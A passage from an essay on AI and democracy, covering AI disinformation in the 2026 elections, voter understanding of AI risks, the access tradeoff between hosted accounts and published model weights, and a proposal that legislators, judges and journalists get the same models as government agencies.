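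Manipulation is harder to rule out. The Cato Institute argues that AI disinformation did not disrupt the 2026 elections and that most voters judge information well. Disinformation is unlikely to explain a 14-point margin, but individual seats are more vulnerable. In Minnesota's first district, Jake Johnson won by 163,154 votes to 162,837, so 159 people switching sides would have reversed the result. Officials there recounted more than 325,000 ballots by hand, which guards against a wrong count but cannot show whether voters were misled. Open spending also matters. Leading the Future, a political network backed by prominent investors and an OpenAI co-founder, started with about $100 million and supported candidates from both parties.

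Many voters also know little about the technology. Mills reports that people in focus groups wondered whether data centres would expand surveillance. After hearing that the buildings support services such as Netflix, they asked why the country needed more data centres when those services already worked. They needed no technical training to ask that sensible question. Experts are better at estimating how likely a model is to help someone make a virus. But whether a 1% risk is worth taking for faster medical research is a moral question, like those Dahl did not want to leave to nuclear experts. AI tools like those that might help legislators could also explain the evidence to citizens.

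Wide access to AI raises a more difficult problem, because the kind of access that best protects people from whoever controls AI is also the most dangerous. If a company provides access through accounts, it can watch for misuse and block dangerous requests, but it can also shut out its critics. If it publishes the model's weights, nobody can take the model away from people who want to resist a government, or from someone who wants to build a weapon.

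Liberal institutions need judges, legislators, opposition parties and journalists to have tools roughly as good as those of the officials they watch, though they may not need everyone to have the most powerful models. A legislature could require any developer that supplies a model to a government agency to offer these groups the same model, with safeguards against using it to build weapons or attack computer systems. It could also forbid the executive to cut off their access.
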